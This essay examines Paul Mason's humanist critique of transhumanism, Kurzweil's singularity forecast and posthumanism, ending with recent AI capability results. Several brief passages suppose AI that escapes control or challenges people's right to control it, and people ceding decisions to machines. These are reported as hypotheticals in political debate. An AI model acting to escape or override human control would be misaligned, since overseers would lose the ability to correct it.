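# Paul Mason's critique of transhumanism and the technological singularity

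## Who is Paul Mason, and which ideas is he arguing against?

Paul Mason is a British journalist and left-wing writer. In *Clear Bright Future: A Radical Defence of the Human Being* (2019), he argues against the idea that intelligent machines will or should supersede people. He therefore opposes transhumanism, the view that people may and should use technology to exceed the biological limits of body and mind. He also opposes hopes for a technological singularity, a predicted point at which machine intelligence grows so fast that human life changes irreversibly. The best-known advocate of both ideas is the American inventor Ray Kurzweil, who predicts the singularity will happen in 2045.

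### From economics reporting to a defence of humanism

Mason made his name in television. He worked for the BBC's current-affairs programme *Newsnight* from 2001 to 2013, then for *Channel 4 News* until 2016, according to *The Last Optimist of the British Left*, Beatty Garcia's interview for the magazine *032c*. He mainly covered the global financial crisis and the protests that followed it. He was economics editor of both programmes, though the author note to *Clear Bright Future* (2019) adds that he started at Channel 4 as digital and culture editor. He left because he wanted to state his own opinions. In *Paul Mason wants to Make Humanism Great Again*, he told The Beaver, the student newspaper of the London School of Economics, that he had just published a book declaring capitalism doomed when he was assigned to cover the quarterly results of the supermarket chain Tesco.

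That book was *PostCapitalism: A Guide to Our Future* (2015), which took a favourable view of technology. Seeger summarises its economics in *Utopian Variations* (2025). Software costs money to make, but each further copy costs almost nothing. Prices depend on scarcity, so goods that anyone can copy without limit undermine the old relationship between wages, work and profit. Mason saw a conflict between this abundance and the monopolies, banks and governments that try to keep information scarce, and he expected capitalism to lose. He also expected automation to reduce the work that people have to do. He pointed to Wikipedia and the Linux operating system as parts of the new economy already growing within the old one. Talking to The Beaver, he called the goal a "post-work, post-scarcity utopia". Critics called it "cyborg socialism", and the newspaper presents *Clear Bright Future* as partly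 his reply to them.

The title of the later book comes from Leon Trotsky. In April 1937, in exile in Mexico, Trotsky addressed the Dewey Commission, an inquiry into the charges that Stalin's prosecutors had brought against him at the Moscow trials. In his closing remarks, which the journal *Fourth International* published in 1947 as *Trotsky's Faith*, he said that a life of successes and failures had only hardened his faith in "the clear, bright future of mankind". Prospect magazine's reviewer found an "unshakable humanist faith" in Mason's book too, and wrote that Marx comes out of it "mostly vindicated".

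Jamie Maxwell, who reviewed the book for the Scottish newspaper *The Herald*, counted four threats to that future: AI together with the technology monopolies that run it, free-market economics, the authoritarian right, and academic postmodernism. Mason connects them through a history in which people were already used to obeying by the time AI reached them. In the extract *Governments are now controlling us through phone algorithms*, he argues that three decades of free-market politics taught people to treat the market as a superhuman guide and to let it overrule their democratic rights. The summary on his website calls the resulting personality the "neoliberal self". When the market system failed, he writes in the extract, racism, nationalism and misogyny took its place, and the leaders who rose with them like the idea of machine control, by which he means that rules and data in a machine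 settle decisions about people without their effective say. On his account, much of the academic left had no defence to offer because it had come to share the belief that there is no human nature and so no logical ground for putting humans above machines.

Mason calls the common element anti-humanism. The term covers any doctrine that denies a shared human nature, a basis for universal rights, or human agency (the power to act on one's own choices and so change one's circumstances). In the extract, he calls market ideology the "gateway drug" to anti-humanism. His own position, radical humanism, is that people share a nature which includes their history, and that they can free themselves by collective action. In *Paul Mason’s Socialist Humanist Manifesto*, a sympathetic review with page references, Anderson quotes Mason as saying that humanism now faces its biggest attack since the days of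 Shakespeare and Galileo.

### Transhumanism

Most of the transhumanists Mason argues against do not think they are attacking humanity. The biologist Julian Huxley coined the word "transhumanism" in 1957, and *Transhumanism* (Farman, 2022), an entry in an encyclopedia of anthropology, quotes his hope that the human species could "transcend itself" as a whole. Huxley meant inner and even spiritual development. The technological programme came later, largely through people who wanted to defeat death. In the 1960s the physics teacher Robert Ettinger proposed storing human bodies at very low temperatures for the future, a practice now known as cryonics. Futurists in California built a movement around such hopes in the 1980s, and in 1998 the philosophers David Pearce and Nick Bostrom founded the World Transhumanist Association.

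Max More, a philosopher who helped lead the Californian movement, supplied a standard definition of transhumanism. The academic paper *Transcendent Conformity* quotes him as saying that transhumanists seek "the continued evolution of human life beyond its current human form" through science and technology. Some of their aims extend those of medicine: longer lives, slower ageing, better bodies and sharper minds. Many also have the stranger hope of moving a mind out of the brain and into a computer. This hope rests on the theory that a mind is fundamentally information, so the material that carries it is incidental and silicon could replace neurons. Farman treats this as the movement's core argument. He adds that it implies a machine intelligence could become conscious and eventually make humans of flesh obsolete.

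Not every transhumanist would accept that description. The Anarchist Library's *Anarchy and Transhumanism*, an insider's account, defines transhumanism only by the belief that people should have more freedom to change themselves and their environment. Transhumanists call the freedom to change one's body "morphological freedom". On this view, living forever, uploading one's mind and waiting for a self-improving AI are interests of some transhumanists that the press mistakes for the whole movement. Transhumanists' politics vary as well. Farman finds free-market individualism dominant in Silicon Valley, but he also describes how the sociologist James Hughes, a former president of the World Transhumanist Association, has tried to distance a socially progressive transhumanism from the billionaires.

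### Kurzweil's argument for the singularity

The idea of a singularity is older than Kurzweil's books. Vinge, a science fiction writer, described it as a point where "our old models must be discarded and a new reality rules", and traced the idea to a conversation the mathematician John von Neumann had in the 1950s. Kurzweil, who now works at Google, added a timetable. He previously worked on machines that recognise printed characters and synthesisers that imitate acoustic instruments.

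Kurzweil's definition of the singularity has shifted a little. In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near* (2005), he defines it as a future period of technological change so fast and deep that it permanently transforms human life. In *The Singularity Is Nearer* (2024), he uses the word more specifically for the merging of human brains with AI. He says explicitly that the word is a metaphor. In his view, growth will stay finite, but present-day minds cannot comprehend what comes afterwards.

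Kurzweil's argument starts from what he calls the law of accelerating returns. Engineers use each generation of information technology to design the next, so capability grows exponentially, multiplying by a constant factor in each period rather than increasing by a constant amount. Kurzweil illustrates this with lily pads that double in number every few days. The lake's owner sees them covering less than 1 percent of the water and goes on holiday. After seven doublings, a 128-fold increase, they cover the whole lake. Kurzweil thinks forecasters underestimate progress in the same way, because any short stretch of an exponential curve looks like a straight line.

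In 2005 he estimated that the overall rate of progress doubles every decade. Measured at the pace of the year 2000, the twentieth century would then contain about 20 years of progress and the twenty-first about 20,000. Counting each decade at its final pace gives roughly these totals. Going back from 2000, the series 10 + 5 + 2.5 and so on approaches 20, and going forward, 20 + 40 + 80 and so on reaches 20,460 after ten decades.

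Kurzweil's main evidence is the falling price of computing. He calculated in 2024 that a dollar bought about 11,200 times as much computing power as it had in 2005, after inflation, and his chart of the trend goes back to 1939. The long record matters to him because he sees Moore's law, the observation that transistors keep shrinking, as one part of a trend that began before transistors existed and will continue after them.

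Kurzweil expects human-level AI next, by 2029. He regards the brain as an information processor that has around a hundred trillion connections working at once, but whose basic operations are several million times slower than those of electronic circuits. Within decades, he expects machines to take over everything the brain does, including emotional and moral intelligence. The date has been stable. According to The New Republic's *The Machines Are Proving Ray Kurzweil Right—Sort Of*, he first named 2029 in 1999, as the year by which an AI would pass a basic version of the Turing test, in which a machine has to pass for a human in conversation. After that, progress should speed up again, because computers would replace human researchers in AI development and work far faster. According to the cover text of the 2024 book, "superintelligent" AI will arrive during the 2030s. The term usually means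 a machine intelligence that outperforms the best humans in practically every field.

Kurzweil expects people to merge with machines rather than be overtaken by them. He forecasts that nanotechnology, or engineering at the scale of molecules, will let them extend their brains with "layers of virtual neurons in the cloud", adding millions of times the computing power that biology gave them. He puts this merger at around 2045. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* reconstructs how he reached that date. One premise is that in the early 2030s a thousand dollars will buy about 10¹⁷ computations per second; another is the world's annual spending on computing. AI Impacts concludes that the date is largely an extrapolation from hardware, combined with a guess at how much machine computation would disrupt human society on a large scale.

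Kurzweil fits all of this into a history of the universe with six epochs: physics and chemistry, biology, brains, technology, the merger of technology with human intelligence, and finally the spread of that intelligence through the cosmos. He knows that many readers see a loss of humanity in the fifth epoch. In 2005 he replied that they are picturing the machines they already know, which lack the subtlety of living things, whereas future technology will match and then exceed the best human traits. He wrote that our species is human because it "inherently seeks to extend its physical and mental reach beyond current limitations". By that definition, merging with a machine is a characteristically human act.

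### A forecast, a value judgement and a piece of advice

In *An AI visionary looks forward to the best of all possible worlds*, a review for *The Spectator*, Honigmann (2024) separated the questions of whether the singularity will happen, whether it will happen on schedule, and whether the world will be better for it, and reported that Kurzweil answers yes to all three. A slightly different division suits Mason's critique, because he cares less about the schedule than about what people should do.

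That superintelligence will come is a forecast. Facts about chips, algorithms and investment count for or against it, and nobody's values do.

Kurzweil also argues that the singularity would be good. He points to history, since literacy has risen and deaths around birth have fallen as technology advanced, and to the badness of death, because he thinks people who die lose everything that gives life meaning. He also devotes a chapter to the dangers, including nuclear war, engineered disease and AI that escapes control, and Honigmann reports that he is "cautiously optimistic" overall. A person can accept his forecast and reject his optimism. Kurzweil himself mentions the computer scientist Bill Joy, who took the exponential view as seriously as he did but disagreed with him about what the changes would mean.

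Mason also argues against the advice that people should merge with superintelligent machines or defer to them. This advice doesn't follow from the forecast or the optimism, since someone could expect superintelligence, welcome its cures for disease, and still refuse to connect it to their brain or take its orders. Merging and deferring are also quite different. Kurzweil recommends merging in the name of human control. Once people can back up and redesign their own minds, he writes in a passage that The New Republic quotes, "humans can be truly responsible for who we are". Someone who defers stays as they are and leaves the decisions to a machine with better judgment. Mason has this possibility in mind when he imagines a machine that could run the country better than its government.

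### Academic posthumanism

Mason also argues against academic posthumanism, a confusingly named body of theory that denies human beings a special place at the centre of thought and politics. It grew out of complaints about humanism that have little to do with computers. Farman describes how European thinkers who spoke of a universal humanity founded on reason excluded women from politics because they supposedly had less of it, and ignored colonised and enslaved peoples altogether. Humanists also set human beings apart from the rest of nature, and critics blame that exceptionalism for the reckless use of nature and for climate change. Posthumanists respond by treating human beings as one part of a web of forces and relations that no one within it can control or reliably predict.

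These writers include N. Katherine Hayles, Rosi Braidotti and Donna Haraway, whose *A Cyborg Manifesto* is a founding text. Mason attacks all three, according to *Radical Humanism and Anthromodernism for the 21st Century*, a review on the P2P Foundation's wiki. The reviewer also summarizes Mason's account of where their ideas came from. It begins with the French Marxist Louis Althusser, who described history as a process without a subject, and continues through postmodernists such as Michel Foucault.

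Transhumanists and posthumanists disagree about nearly everything that matters here. *Transcendent Conformity* describes transhumanism as a "hyper-humanism", a trust in human reason so strong that it expects reason to carry the species beyond itself. Foucault foresaw the end of this rational, self-directing human. Kurzweil argues from the falling price of computing, while posthumanists mostly argue over who counts as human and why the category should carry such authority. In *Eleven Takes on Critical Posthumanism*, Herbrechter (2026) is impatient with the popular notion that people used to be human and are now becoming posthuman through technology, whether as cyborgs or by giving way to AI, and he writes that this notion is transhumanism.

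Mason distinguishes critical posthumanism from transhumanism differently than Herbrechter does. In the second part of his interview with the student newspaper The Beaver, *If Brexit’s the worst thing that happens to Britain, I’ll be relieved*, he defined critical posthumanism as the claim that technological change and social fragmentation have already taken away people's status as human beings. Herbrechter would attribute the technological part of that claim to the transhumanists. Mason thinks the two schools share the problem that concerns him, since neither leaves people a basis for demanding control over a machine. Anderson quotes the passage in which Mason asks readers "are we already post-human?" and calls on each of them to consciously choose to answer no.

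## Why does Mason reject transhumanism and the singularity?

Mason does not mention Kurzweil, transhumanism or the singularity by name in the published extract from his book, or in his interviews with *032c* and The Beaver. Seeger nevertheless lists the book among critical accounts of transhumanism, and Mason's views on Silicon Valley fit that description. When Beatty Garcia asked him how his hopes for technology differ from those of Mark Zuckerberg and Elon Musk, he replied that Silicon Valley's utopias are "hyper-individualized" and tend towards anti-humanism in two ways. One is "machine worship", which belittles all humans in relation to all machines. The other is a "man-superman break", the idea that people who have recognised their own power count for more than people who have not.

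Both complaints are compatible with expecting superintelligence. In the extract, Mason writes that as AI develops it will become "very easy" for people to lose control of information machines altogether, and he imagines people accepting machine control within the next hundred years. A review in New Humanist (2019) points out that it matters little to his thesis whether Google's Duplex phone assistant has passed the Turing test. He worries that people have already begun to see machines as potential equals. He therefore disagrees with Kurzweil mostly about what value superintelligence would have and who would control it.

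### "Mysticism about machines"

Anderson quotes Mason as wanting to dispel "mysticism about machines" and as claiming that a "new mysticism of science" is one of the strongest supports of anti-humanism. Mason's example is the belief that human freedom is already limited and that free will will become impossible once computers outdo our brains. He also discusses experiments in which people's brains seem to start an action before they consciously decide to act, which some neuroscientists take as evidence against free will. Prospect reads even the book's digressions into physics as an attempt to rescue free will.

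New Humanist doubts that this belief is as widespread as Mason thinks. The reviewer calls the neuroscience a niche field and finds it a stretch to cite the popularity of *Game of Thrones* as a sign of fatalism. That seems right, but Mason's worry doesn't require many people to have read about the experiments. By fatalism he means a state of mind in which, as he told Beatty Garcia, "people can't imagine their own actions producing better outcomes". Anyone who thinks the singularity is bound to happen has little reason to campaign over how companies build AI.

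The word "mysticism" has a Marxist background. Marx used "fetishism" to mean treating things that people have made as if they had powers of their own. According to *Contemporary Marxism a Flag Without an Army* (2019), a hostile review in The American Interest, Mason argues that people have fetishised globalisation, the market and technology, and so have refused to make political choices about them. Kurzweil's price curve is easy to fetishise in the same way. It continues through successive generations of hardware and can look like a law of nature, but people chose to pay for the machines at every point on it.

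Kurzweil also uses openly religious language. In a passage from *The Singularity Is Near*, reproduced in *Technofuture Eden* (Reynolds, 2020), he writes that evolution moves inexorably towards a conception of God without ever quite reaching it, and that freeing thought from its biological form is "an essentially spiritual undertaking". Seeger cites the philosopher John Gray, who compares transhumanists to the ancient Gnostics, for whom life in a body was a fall from pure spirit. The charge of mysticism therefore fits some transhumanist writing rather well, but it doesn't refute the forecast, because someone who reveres a trend can still have measured it correctly.

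Mason also opposes the mystics with what the reviewer on the P2P Foundation's wiki describes as a materialist theory of information, based on modern science and Marx's labour theory of value. He directs it against the "digital idealism" of technology companies that see their projects as above earthly concerns. In Marx's theory, a commodity's value comes from the human labour that society needs to produce it, and a machine only passes on the value of the labour that went into building it. If workers spend 1,000 hours making a machine that wears out after producing 10,000 items, each item carries six minutes of their labour. Applied to computers, this implies that a technology company's wealth comes from people, even if its owners barely notice them.

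This argument may have force as a claim about who deserves the profits, but Kurzweil's claim is about capability. In a passage from his 2024 book that Smith quotes in a blog for *The Times of Israel*, he writes that the laws of physics allow growth to continue until non-biological intelligence is "trillions of times more powerful" than all of today's civilisation, computers included. A theory of economic value does not limit how capable AI can become. If an AI designed a drug without any human help, the drug would still cure the patient even if, in Marxist terms, the AI had created no value.

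The materialist theory bears more directly on the hope of uploading minds. Seeger quotes N. Katherine Hayles, who defines transhumanism as a way of thinking that "privileges informational pattern over material instantiation" and so treats the body as an accident of history. A materialist can answer that no pattern exists without something physical to carry it, but Kurzweil accepts this. He wants to change the carrier, and a mind's need for a physical carrier doesn't show that the carrier has to be made of neurons.

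Mason would need an argument about brains in particular, and a reviewer in The American Interest doubts that materialists have one. The reviewer complains that when materialists are asked what thinking is, they can only talk about "brain wiring", which explains what the brain does but not what a thought is. The reviewer wants to leave room for questions about the soul. Kurzweil could draw the opposite conclusion, since anyone who believes that thought is entirely physical has no obvious reason to deny that a different physical system could think.

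### From Nietzsche and Althusser to Haraway

Mason also makes a historical argument. He asks why people have so little to say in their own defense when told that machines will surpass them, and traces this to two traditions. The P2P Foundation's reviewer calls Nietzsche, on the right, and Althusser, on the left, the "two godfathers" of anti-humanism in Mason's account.

Nietzsche took hierarchy among people for granted and regarded the pursuit of equality as decadence. Mason traces his influence from the fascism of the 1930s to the present far right. Paraphrasing the Marxist philosopher Georg Lukács, he writes that Nietzsche's genius was to develop a "reactionary, romantic pessimism for all time", which each new generation of rebels who hate the working class can rediscover. Mason also told The Beaver that computers programmed with Nietzsche's philosophy are "going to assume they're the Superman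 and destroy you", and insisted that the point was not facile.

Althusser became an anti-humanist for a different reason: he was defending the Leninist party against humanists in the New Left. He rejected the young Marx's writings on human nature, read *Capital* as an anti-humanist book, and treated people as components of a "process without a subject". Mason links French theory to AI by remarking that "machine" would be an accurate word for such a process. He also thinks that if people are components, it is hard to see who could make a revolution. Anderson quotes Mason's description of Lenin's party as Althusser's "escape hatch" from this problem, since a small group of intellectuals and advanced workers would jolt the masses out of their passivity.

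On Mason's account, Foucault kept the process but discarded Marxism, class, capital and finally the possibility of knowing the world, leaving "an anti-theory about human beings". By the 1990s postmodernists were repeating themselves, and posthumanists such as Haraway took over, hoping to free people by dissolving the boundaries between human, machine and nature. Mason also attributes the change to universities no longer making money from postmodernism, because it gave them "no operational knowledge".

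Because of this history, Mason wants readers to answer no when he asks whether we are already post-human. He believes that every person, whether a transgender activist in London or a factory worker in Guangdong, has "a universal quality from which inalienable human rights derive". Someone who agrees that humanity is over has given up that quality, and with it the grounds for objecting when a far-right government or an algorithm treats people as inferior. Mason calls the answer a conscious choice. Since nobody can settle a fact by choosing, this makes more sense if "human" is partly a status that people grant one another and can withdraw.

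Critics have found fault with several parts of the intellectual lineage Mason traces. Mason criticises Haraway for wanting to banish the dualisms of mind and body, nature and machine, "even man versus woman". The New Humanist reviewer replies that feminist and queer thinkers have valued technology because it can dissolve such boundaries. By defending them, Mason risks setting himself against the transgender activist whose rights he says he is protecting. The reviewer also finds his complaint about postmodernists and truth familiar.

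The P2P Foundation's reviewer, who admires the book, objects to its treatment of the "new materialists" and "speculative realists". These philosophers put people and objects on the same causal level. Bruno Latour described Louis Pasteur as "an event occurring to lactic yeast", and Mason complains that for Graham Harman a Lego brick is as capable of knowing the world as a person. Mason sees these philosophers as the latest product of postmodernism. The reviewer replies that they openly oppose postmodernism and that this is practically the reason their movement exists. Although most of them reject humanism, the reviewer argues that humanists could treat them as allies against relativism.

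Hayles is an even stranger target for Mason. He attacks her as a posthumanist, yet her complaint that transhumanists prize patterns over bodies is close to his own complaint about digital idealism. The paper *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations* puts the two schools at opposite ends of a political axis, with techno-utopians in the "up wing" and critical posthumanists in the "down wing". Mason has some support for grouping them, however. According to The New York Review of Books, Adam Kirsch's *The Revolt Against Humanity* pairs transhumanists with environmental pessimists because both believe that the human era is close to its end and that people should welcome this. Mason is troubled by the same resemblance, although his posthumanists are not quite Kirsch's pessimists.

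None of this history is evidence against Kurzweil's forecast, because the forecast does not draw on Althusser's ideas and computing would have become cheaper without Foucault's work.

### The transhumanists' reply

Many transhumanists would be surprised to be called anti-humanists. Farman reports in the Open Encyclopedia of Anthropology that they claim humanism and the Enlightenment as their true heritage and argue that people have always used tools. Some outside observers agree that the movement is rooted in humanism. Seeger quotes the posthumanist theorist Cary Wolfe, a critic of the movement, who calls transhumanism "an intensification of humanism".

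Transhumanists also defend enhancement in terms of rights and welfare. In FUTURES Podcast's *History of Transhumanism w/ Max More & Natasha Vita-More*, More calls morphological freedom a right. In the same podcast's *We Have Always Been Cyborgs w/ Stefan Lorenz Sorgner*, the philosopher Sorgner argues that breaking free of our present limitations increases our chances of living a good life, which philosophers have always sought. In his essay *In Defense of Posthuman Dignity* (2005), Nick Bostrom answered the fear that enhancement would degrade people. He argued for a concept of dignity broad enough to include posthumans, so that granting it to them takes nothing from anyone else.

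Mason's own view of human nature makes these replies hard for him to reject. "There is a human essence, and that essence is to change ourselves," he told Beatty Garcia. In *PostCapitalism*, in a passage that Seeger quotes, he expected "the emergence of a new kind of human being" to help bring capitalism down. Kurzweil similarly defines our species as the one that seeks to go beyond its limitations. If people stay human when they are remade over the course of history, a transhumanist can fairly ask why being remade by an implant would stop them being human.

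Mason could answer that it matters who does the changing. His examples of self-transformation are collective. He says that people who occupy a square or join a picket line gain a power that never leaves them, and that they can bring others along. More's right belongs to individuals, and those with money will be able to use it first. The "man-superman break" is a serious objection here, because a society in which the rich buy better minds would have the kind of biological hierarchy that the far right only imagines. But it is an objection to unequal access, so a transhumanist who wanted a public health service to supply enhancements could share it.

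The complaint about machine worship is harder to assess. Seeger describes transhumanists who regard the body's frailty as a "bug" in the programming of the human machine, which does sound belittling. But doctors routinely treat frailty as a defect without thinking less of their patients. Mason has a good case against a certain politics of enhancement, but a much weaker one against enhancement itself.

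### A fully automated society

New Humanist quotes Mason's own call to "aim straight for the goal of a classless, cooperative and fully automated society", and comments that this sounds a lot like Aaron Bastani's *Fully Automated Luxury Communism*, published the same year. The American Interest calls the book's main hope, a world without private property or any need for work, "absurd on its face". Even for readers who like that hope, it is awkward that Mason asks people to defy "machine logic" in their daily lives while also wanting machines to do all the work.

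Mason writes that for 200 years a successful strategy of industry has been to move workers "to the side" of a process, where they observe while a machine runs with temporary and limited autonomy. He does not object to this, but he sees a danger once machines can give themselves instructions, because humanity may then step aside permanently. He would therefore automate labour but keep humans in control.

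This works for a cotton mill but less well for AI, because much modern labour consists of making decisions. Someone who draws up a hospital's rota or judges a claim for benefits exercises power over other people. Machines that take over such jobs also take over that power, so a society in which people keep it isn't fully automated. Mason could accept a compromise in which people set the goals, keep a veto and leave the rest to machines, but that is a more modest utopia than the one he proposes.

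Mason also needs the utopia to be achieved through politics. Seeger, discussing other writers on postcapitalism, argues that technological progress does not necessarily bring social justice, and points to the film *Blade Runner 2049*, in which an oligarch owns the artificial workers that have replaced human labour. Mason would probably agree, since he told The Beaver that "the state needs to make this happen". The American Interest complains that he never explains concretely how the change would happen.

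Mason's idea of a post-work society depends on his own forecast that new jobs won't replace the old ones. He told Beatty Garcia that "if we do it right, there won't be any jobs created", and cited experts at the bank J.P. Morgan, the consultancy McKinsey and Oxford University against those who expect otherwise. He therefore can't dismiss the singularity by arguing that machines will always need people to do the difficult parts.

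### If the forecast is right

Kurzweil's record only moderately supports his dates. In 2010 he rated his own predictions 86 percent accurate, but according to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) some independent estimates were much lower. His forecasts of human-level AI and of the merger need separate evidence, because the merger depends on nanotechnology as well as computing and might not follow even if human-level AI arrived on schedule.

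If Kurzweil is right about superintelligence, the labour theory of value sets no limit on what machines can do, and the claim that they outperform us will no longer be mystical. Mason's objection to fatalism would become more urgent, because people would have only a few years to decide who owns such systems and what they may do. His objection to machine worship would also stand. Being better at every job does not entitle a machine to more consideration, just as a brilliant surgeon has no more human rights than the patient. Automation would be a harder problem for him than it was in 2019, because machines that could do the work of his utopia could also run it.

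## What does Mason think separates people from intelligent machines?

Mason expects that at some point this century a machine will be clever enough to ask people what gives them the right to control it. In *Popular Front 2.0*, an interview for the online magazine The Quietus, he told Brooks that people who have deferred to the market for forty years would have no answer and would just concede the point. He thinks they need a theory of what a human being is, and his own starts from a list of things that only people can do.

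### The list of capacities

Mason lists the traits he thinks separate people from intelligent machines on page 138 of *Clear Bright Future*, and the P2P Foundation's reviewer gives the fullest account of the list. People keep learning all their lives and develop a self-conscious identity. They teach each other to reason, which Mason defines as making "conscious, reversible choices between two or more actions", and they can do logic in their heads. They imagine things before making them, and they make the tools they need. Their languages are complex enough to describe worlds that don't exist, and they can change those languages at will. Like other animals, they live in hierarchical groups, but they can deliberately change or reject the hierarchy.

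Anderson finds most of these ideas in Marx, who wrote in *Capital* that even the worst architect differs from the best bee by building the house in imagination first. Anderson also wishes Mason had said more about what people have in common with other animals, though Mason does acknowledge that chimps and baboons live in groups too.

The P2P Foundation's reviewer points out that a liberal could accept the whole list. According to the reviewer, liberals see human beings as products of their genes who have hardly changed since the species appeared. Mason wants a theory in which people can change human nature, so he turns to Marx's early writings.

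### Species-being, Tomasello and history

In his 1844 manuscripts, Marx used the term species-being for the free, conscious and social activity that distinguishes humans. The reviewer in The American Interest, who thinks Mason follows Marx fairly accurately here, explains that people are unusual among animals because they work for others they may never meet. They also put part of themselves into the things they make and then treat those things as powers above them, which Marx called alienation. In the factories of Marx's day, the owner took the product as soon as the worker finished it. According to the reviewer, Mason thinks financial firms and technology companies now separate people from their work in a similar way, and that this may be worse because people aren't allowed to understand how the new systems operate.

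Mason relies for scientific support on Michael Tomasello, a psychologist who compares young children with great apes. In Tomasello's experiments, one-year-olds point to show an adult where a missing object is, whereas apes rarely point just to inform someone. Mason draws on this research to argue that people developed language and culture "less as a way of transmitting knowledge" than as a way of organising collaboration, which gave the species its main evolutionary advantage.

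He then argues that if language and culture evolved, they belong to human nature as much as hands do. People have changed both throughout history, so they have been remaking their own nature, and "human nature includes both biology and history". Mason had already applied this idea to the recent past in his essay *Who is Eleni Haifa?*, where he argued that technology, poor economic prospects and greater personal freedom changed human character sometime in the 2000s, much as Virginia Woolf thought it had changed in 1910.

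In *Self-Realization, Ethics and Socialism*, Eagleton raises a problem for another Marxist, Sean Sayers, that also applies to Mason. If human nature is entirely historical, it is hard to see why anyone should call it a nature. A nature that can change within a decade also seems a weak basis for rights that everyone is supposed to have always had. Mason can reply that the power to change, which he regards as the human essence, stays constant. He told *Big Issue North* that no other species changes itself and its surroundings by nature. This reply works, but it means that people share only a very general nature.

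Mason also thinks humans as a species have a telos, or goal, which the summary of his talk *A Radical Defence of the Human Being* describes as freeing themselves. He told The Beaver that evolution made people "engineers, imagineers, linguists, co-operators" by complete accident, and that over time they could probably free themselves from want, although nothing guarantees it. He thinks a theory of human nature with this kind of goal entitles people to demand control of machines.

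Mason's claim that people evolved by accident is hard to reconcile with his claim that their goal is to free themselves. If evolution had no purpose in producing cooperative toolmakers, people's ability to free themselves doesn't show that they ought to, or that they have a better claim to control than something else with the same abilities. Mason also selects the attractive abilities. The American Interest's reviewer notes that Mason cites Aristotle for the view that people are social and altruistic, but leaves out Aristotle's political animal, who quarrels with others about fundamental questions and competes with them for mastery.

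### Free will

Mason defines reasoning as conscious choice, so he has to defend free will. In the 2019 RNZ radio interview *Why human beings need to resist the machines*, he complained that academics keep describing people as a bag of bones, DNA and experiences whose behaviour is wholly predetermined. He told The Irish Times that his chief enemy among popular authors is the historian Yuval Noah Harari, whom he called the pope of a "folk religion of fatalism". An Inference review of Harari's *Homo Deus* quotes the line "Organisms are algorithms", and a Fair Observer article quotes Harari as saying that neuroscience has shown free will does not exist.

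Mason and Harari disagree partly because they define "algorithm" differently. In the published extract from his book, Mason defines an algorithm as instructions for solving a problem that a human has devised and written down. Nobody devised people, so they can't be algorithms in this sense. Harari means any methodical series of steps that leads to a decision, whether an engineer or natural selection produced it. Mason's definition also oddly excludes much of a present-day language model, because engineers write the procedure for training it but nobody writes down what it learns.

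In a passage reproduced in Why Evolution Is True's *Is belief in free will dangerous?* (2018), Harari also warns that believing in free will is dangerous because people who trust it to protect them from manipulation become more vulnerable to it. Mason fears instead that people who stop believing in free will stop resisting. Both could be right, since someone can join a protest and still accept that advertisements affect them. Mason writes in the extract that companies and governments can predict people's next moves, so he can't think that human choices are unpredictable.

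Mason discusses neuroscience research on the timing of decisions. In the 1980s Benjamin Libet asked people to flex a wrist whenever they felt like it and to note on a fast clock when they first felt the urge. Brain activity began about half a second before the movement, but people reported the urge only about a fifth of a second before it. In *Life after capitalism*, a New Statesman review, O'Connell (2019) found Mason's digression on these experiments interesting but wondered what it was meant to show.

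Mason's definition of reasoning suggests that picking a moment to flex a wrist is hardly reasoning, because nothing depends on it. A reversible choice is one a person can think over and take back, and Libet himself believed that people could still veto the movement after they felt the urge.

In interviews, however, Mason mostly appeals to practice. He told Beatty Garcia about a 2019 protest outside Parliament, where thousands of people stood on the pavement beside a field that the authorities had reserved for broadcasters. The protesters lifted the barriers and walked in, and he could feel many of them suddenly realise that they could do this. He likewise expects people who overthrow capitalism to do it consciously, "not as the unconscious puppets of historical forces" (quoted in Taaffe, 2019, *Socialism or pessimism*).

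The story about the barriers is good evidence against fatalism, because people who had assumed they could do nothing found out otherwise. But it isn't evidence against determinism, since a determinist would say that earlier causes, including the sight of an empty field, made them lift the barriers.

Mason may not need to refute determinism, though. Compatibilist philosophers hold that people act freely when they act on their own reasons, whatever caused those reasons. A reviewer of *Determined*, the neuroscientist Robert Sapolsky's book against free will, objects in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews that Sapolsky just defines free will as requiring determinism to be false. The reviewer in Philosophy Now is more pessimistic about finding room for responsibility in a world of physical causes. Still, compatibilism suits Mason because, as a materialist, he can't appeal to a soul.

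Compatibilism doesn't clearly separate people from machines. A program that weighs several options and acts on the result might be free in the same sense. Claiming that human choices escape physical causes through quantum uncertainty wouldn't help either, since engineers can build a chip that draws random numbers from quantum events, and nobody credits the chip with free will. According to The Irish Times' *Clear Bright Future review*, Mason himself blames ideas about quantum uncertainty, spread by postmodernists, for encouraging fatalism. His defence of free will gives people a reason to act, but it doesn't identify anything they have that a machine could never have.

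### Testing the list on machines

Mason drew up his list to distinguish people from other animals, but a computer may have abilities that no chimpanzee has.

Logic is the clearest case. Mason was already writing in 2019 of software that could pose questions people "may not even be able to formulate", a phrase Maxwell quotes in his review for *The Herald*. By late 2026 AI was also answering questions that people had failed to answer. The Prindle Institute's *The Value of Human-Made Goods* mentions that an Anthropic employee announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about prime numbers, made with the help of the company's model Claude.

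In December an internal Anthropic model settled the invariant subspace problem, as the mathematics blog Matemáticas y sus fronteras reported in *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (December 2026). Every square matrix of complex numbers maps at least one line through the origin into itself. In a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space, the counterpart of a matrix is a bounded linear operator. The problem is whether every such operator maps some closed subspace into itself, other than the zero subspace and the whole space. The model found an operator that does not. Anthropic's researchers confirmed the argument, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

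This result is also relevant to Mason's claim about imagining a thing before making it. Building a counterexample requires working out which properties it needs and then finding a construction that has them. That is close to what Marx's architect does, unless "imagine" means having a conscious picture in mind.

There is similar evidence from more ordinary work. The Remote Labor Index gives AI agents real freelance projects and counts how often the result is at least as good as a human professional's. When Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in *Remote Labor Index* (October 2025), the best agent succeeded on 2.5 percent of projects. In *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (November 2026), Anthropic reported a score of 41.3 percent for Claude Fable 5.2. The model still fell short on more than half of the projects, so people remain better at much of this work. But the score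 rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months, so the remaining gap is weak evidence of a permanent difference between people and machines.

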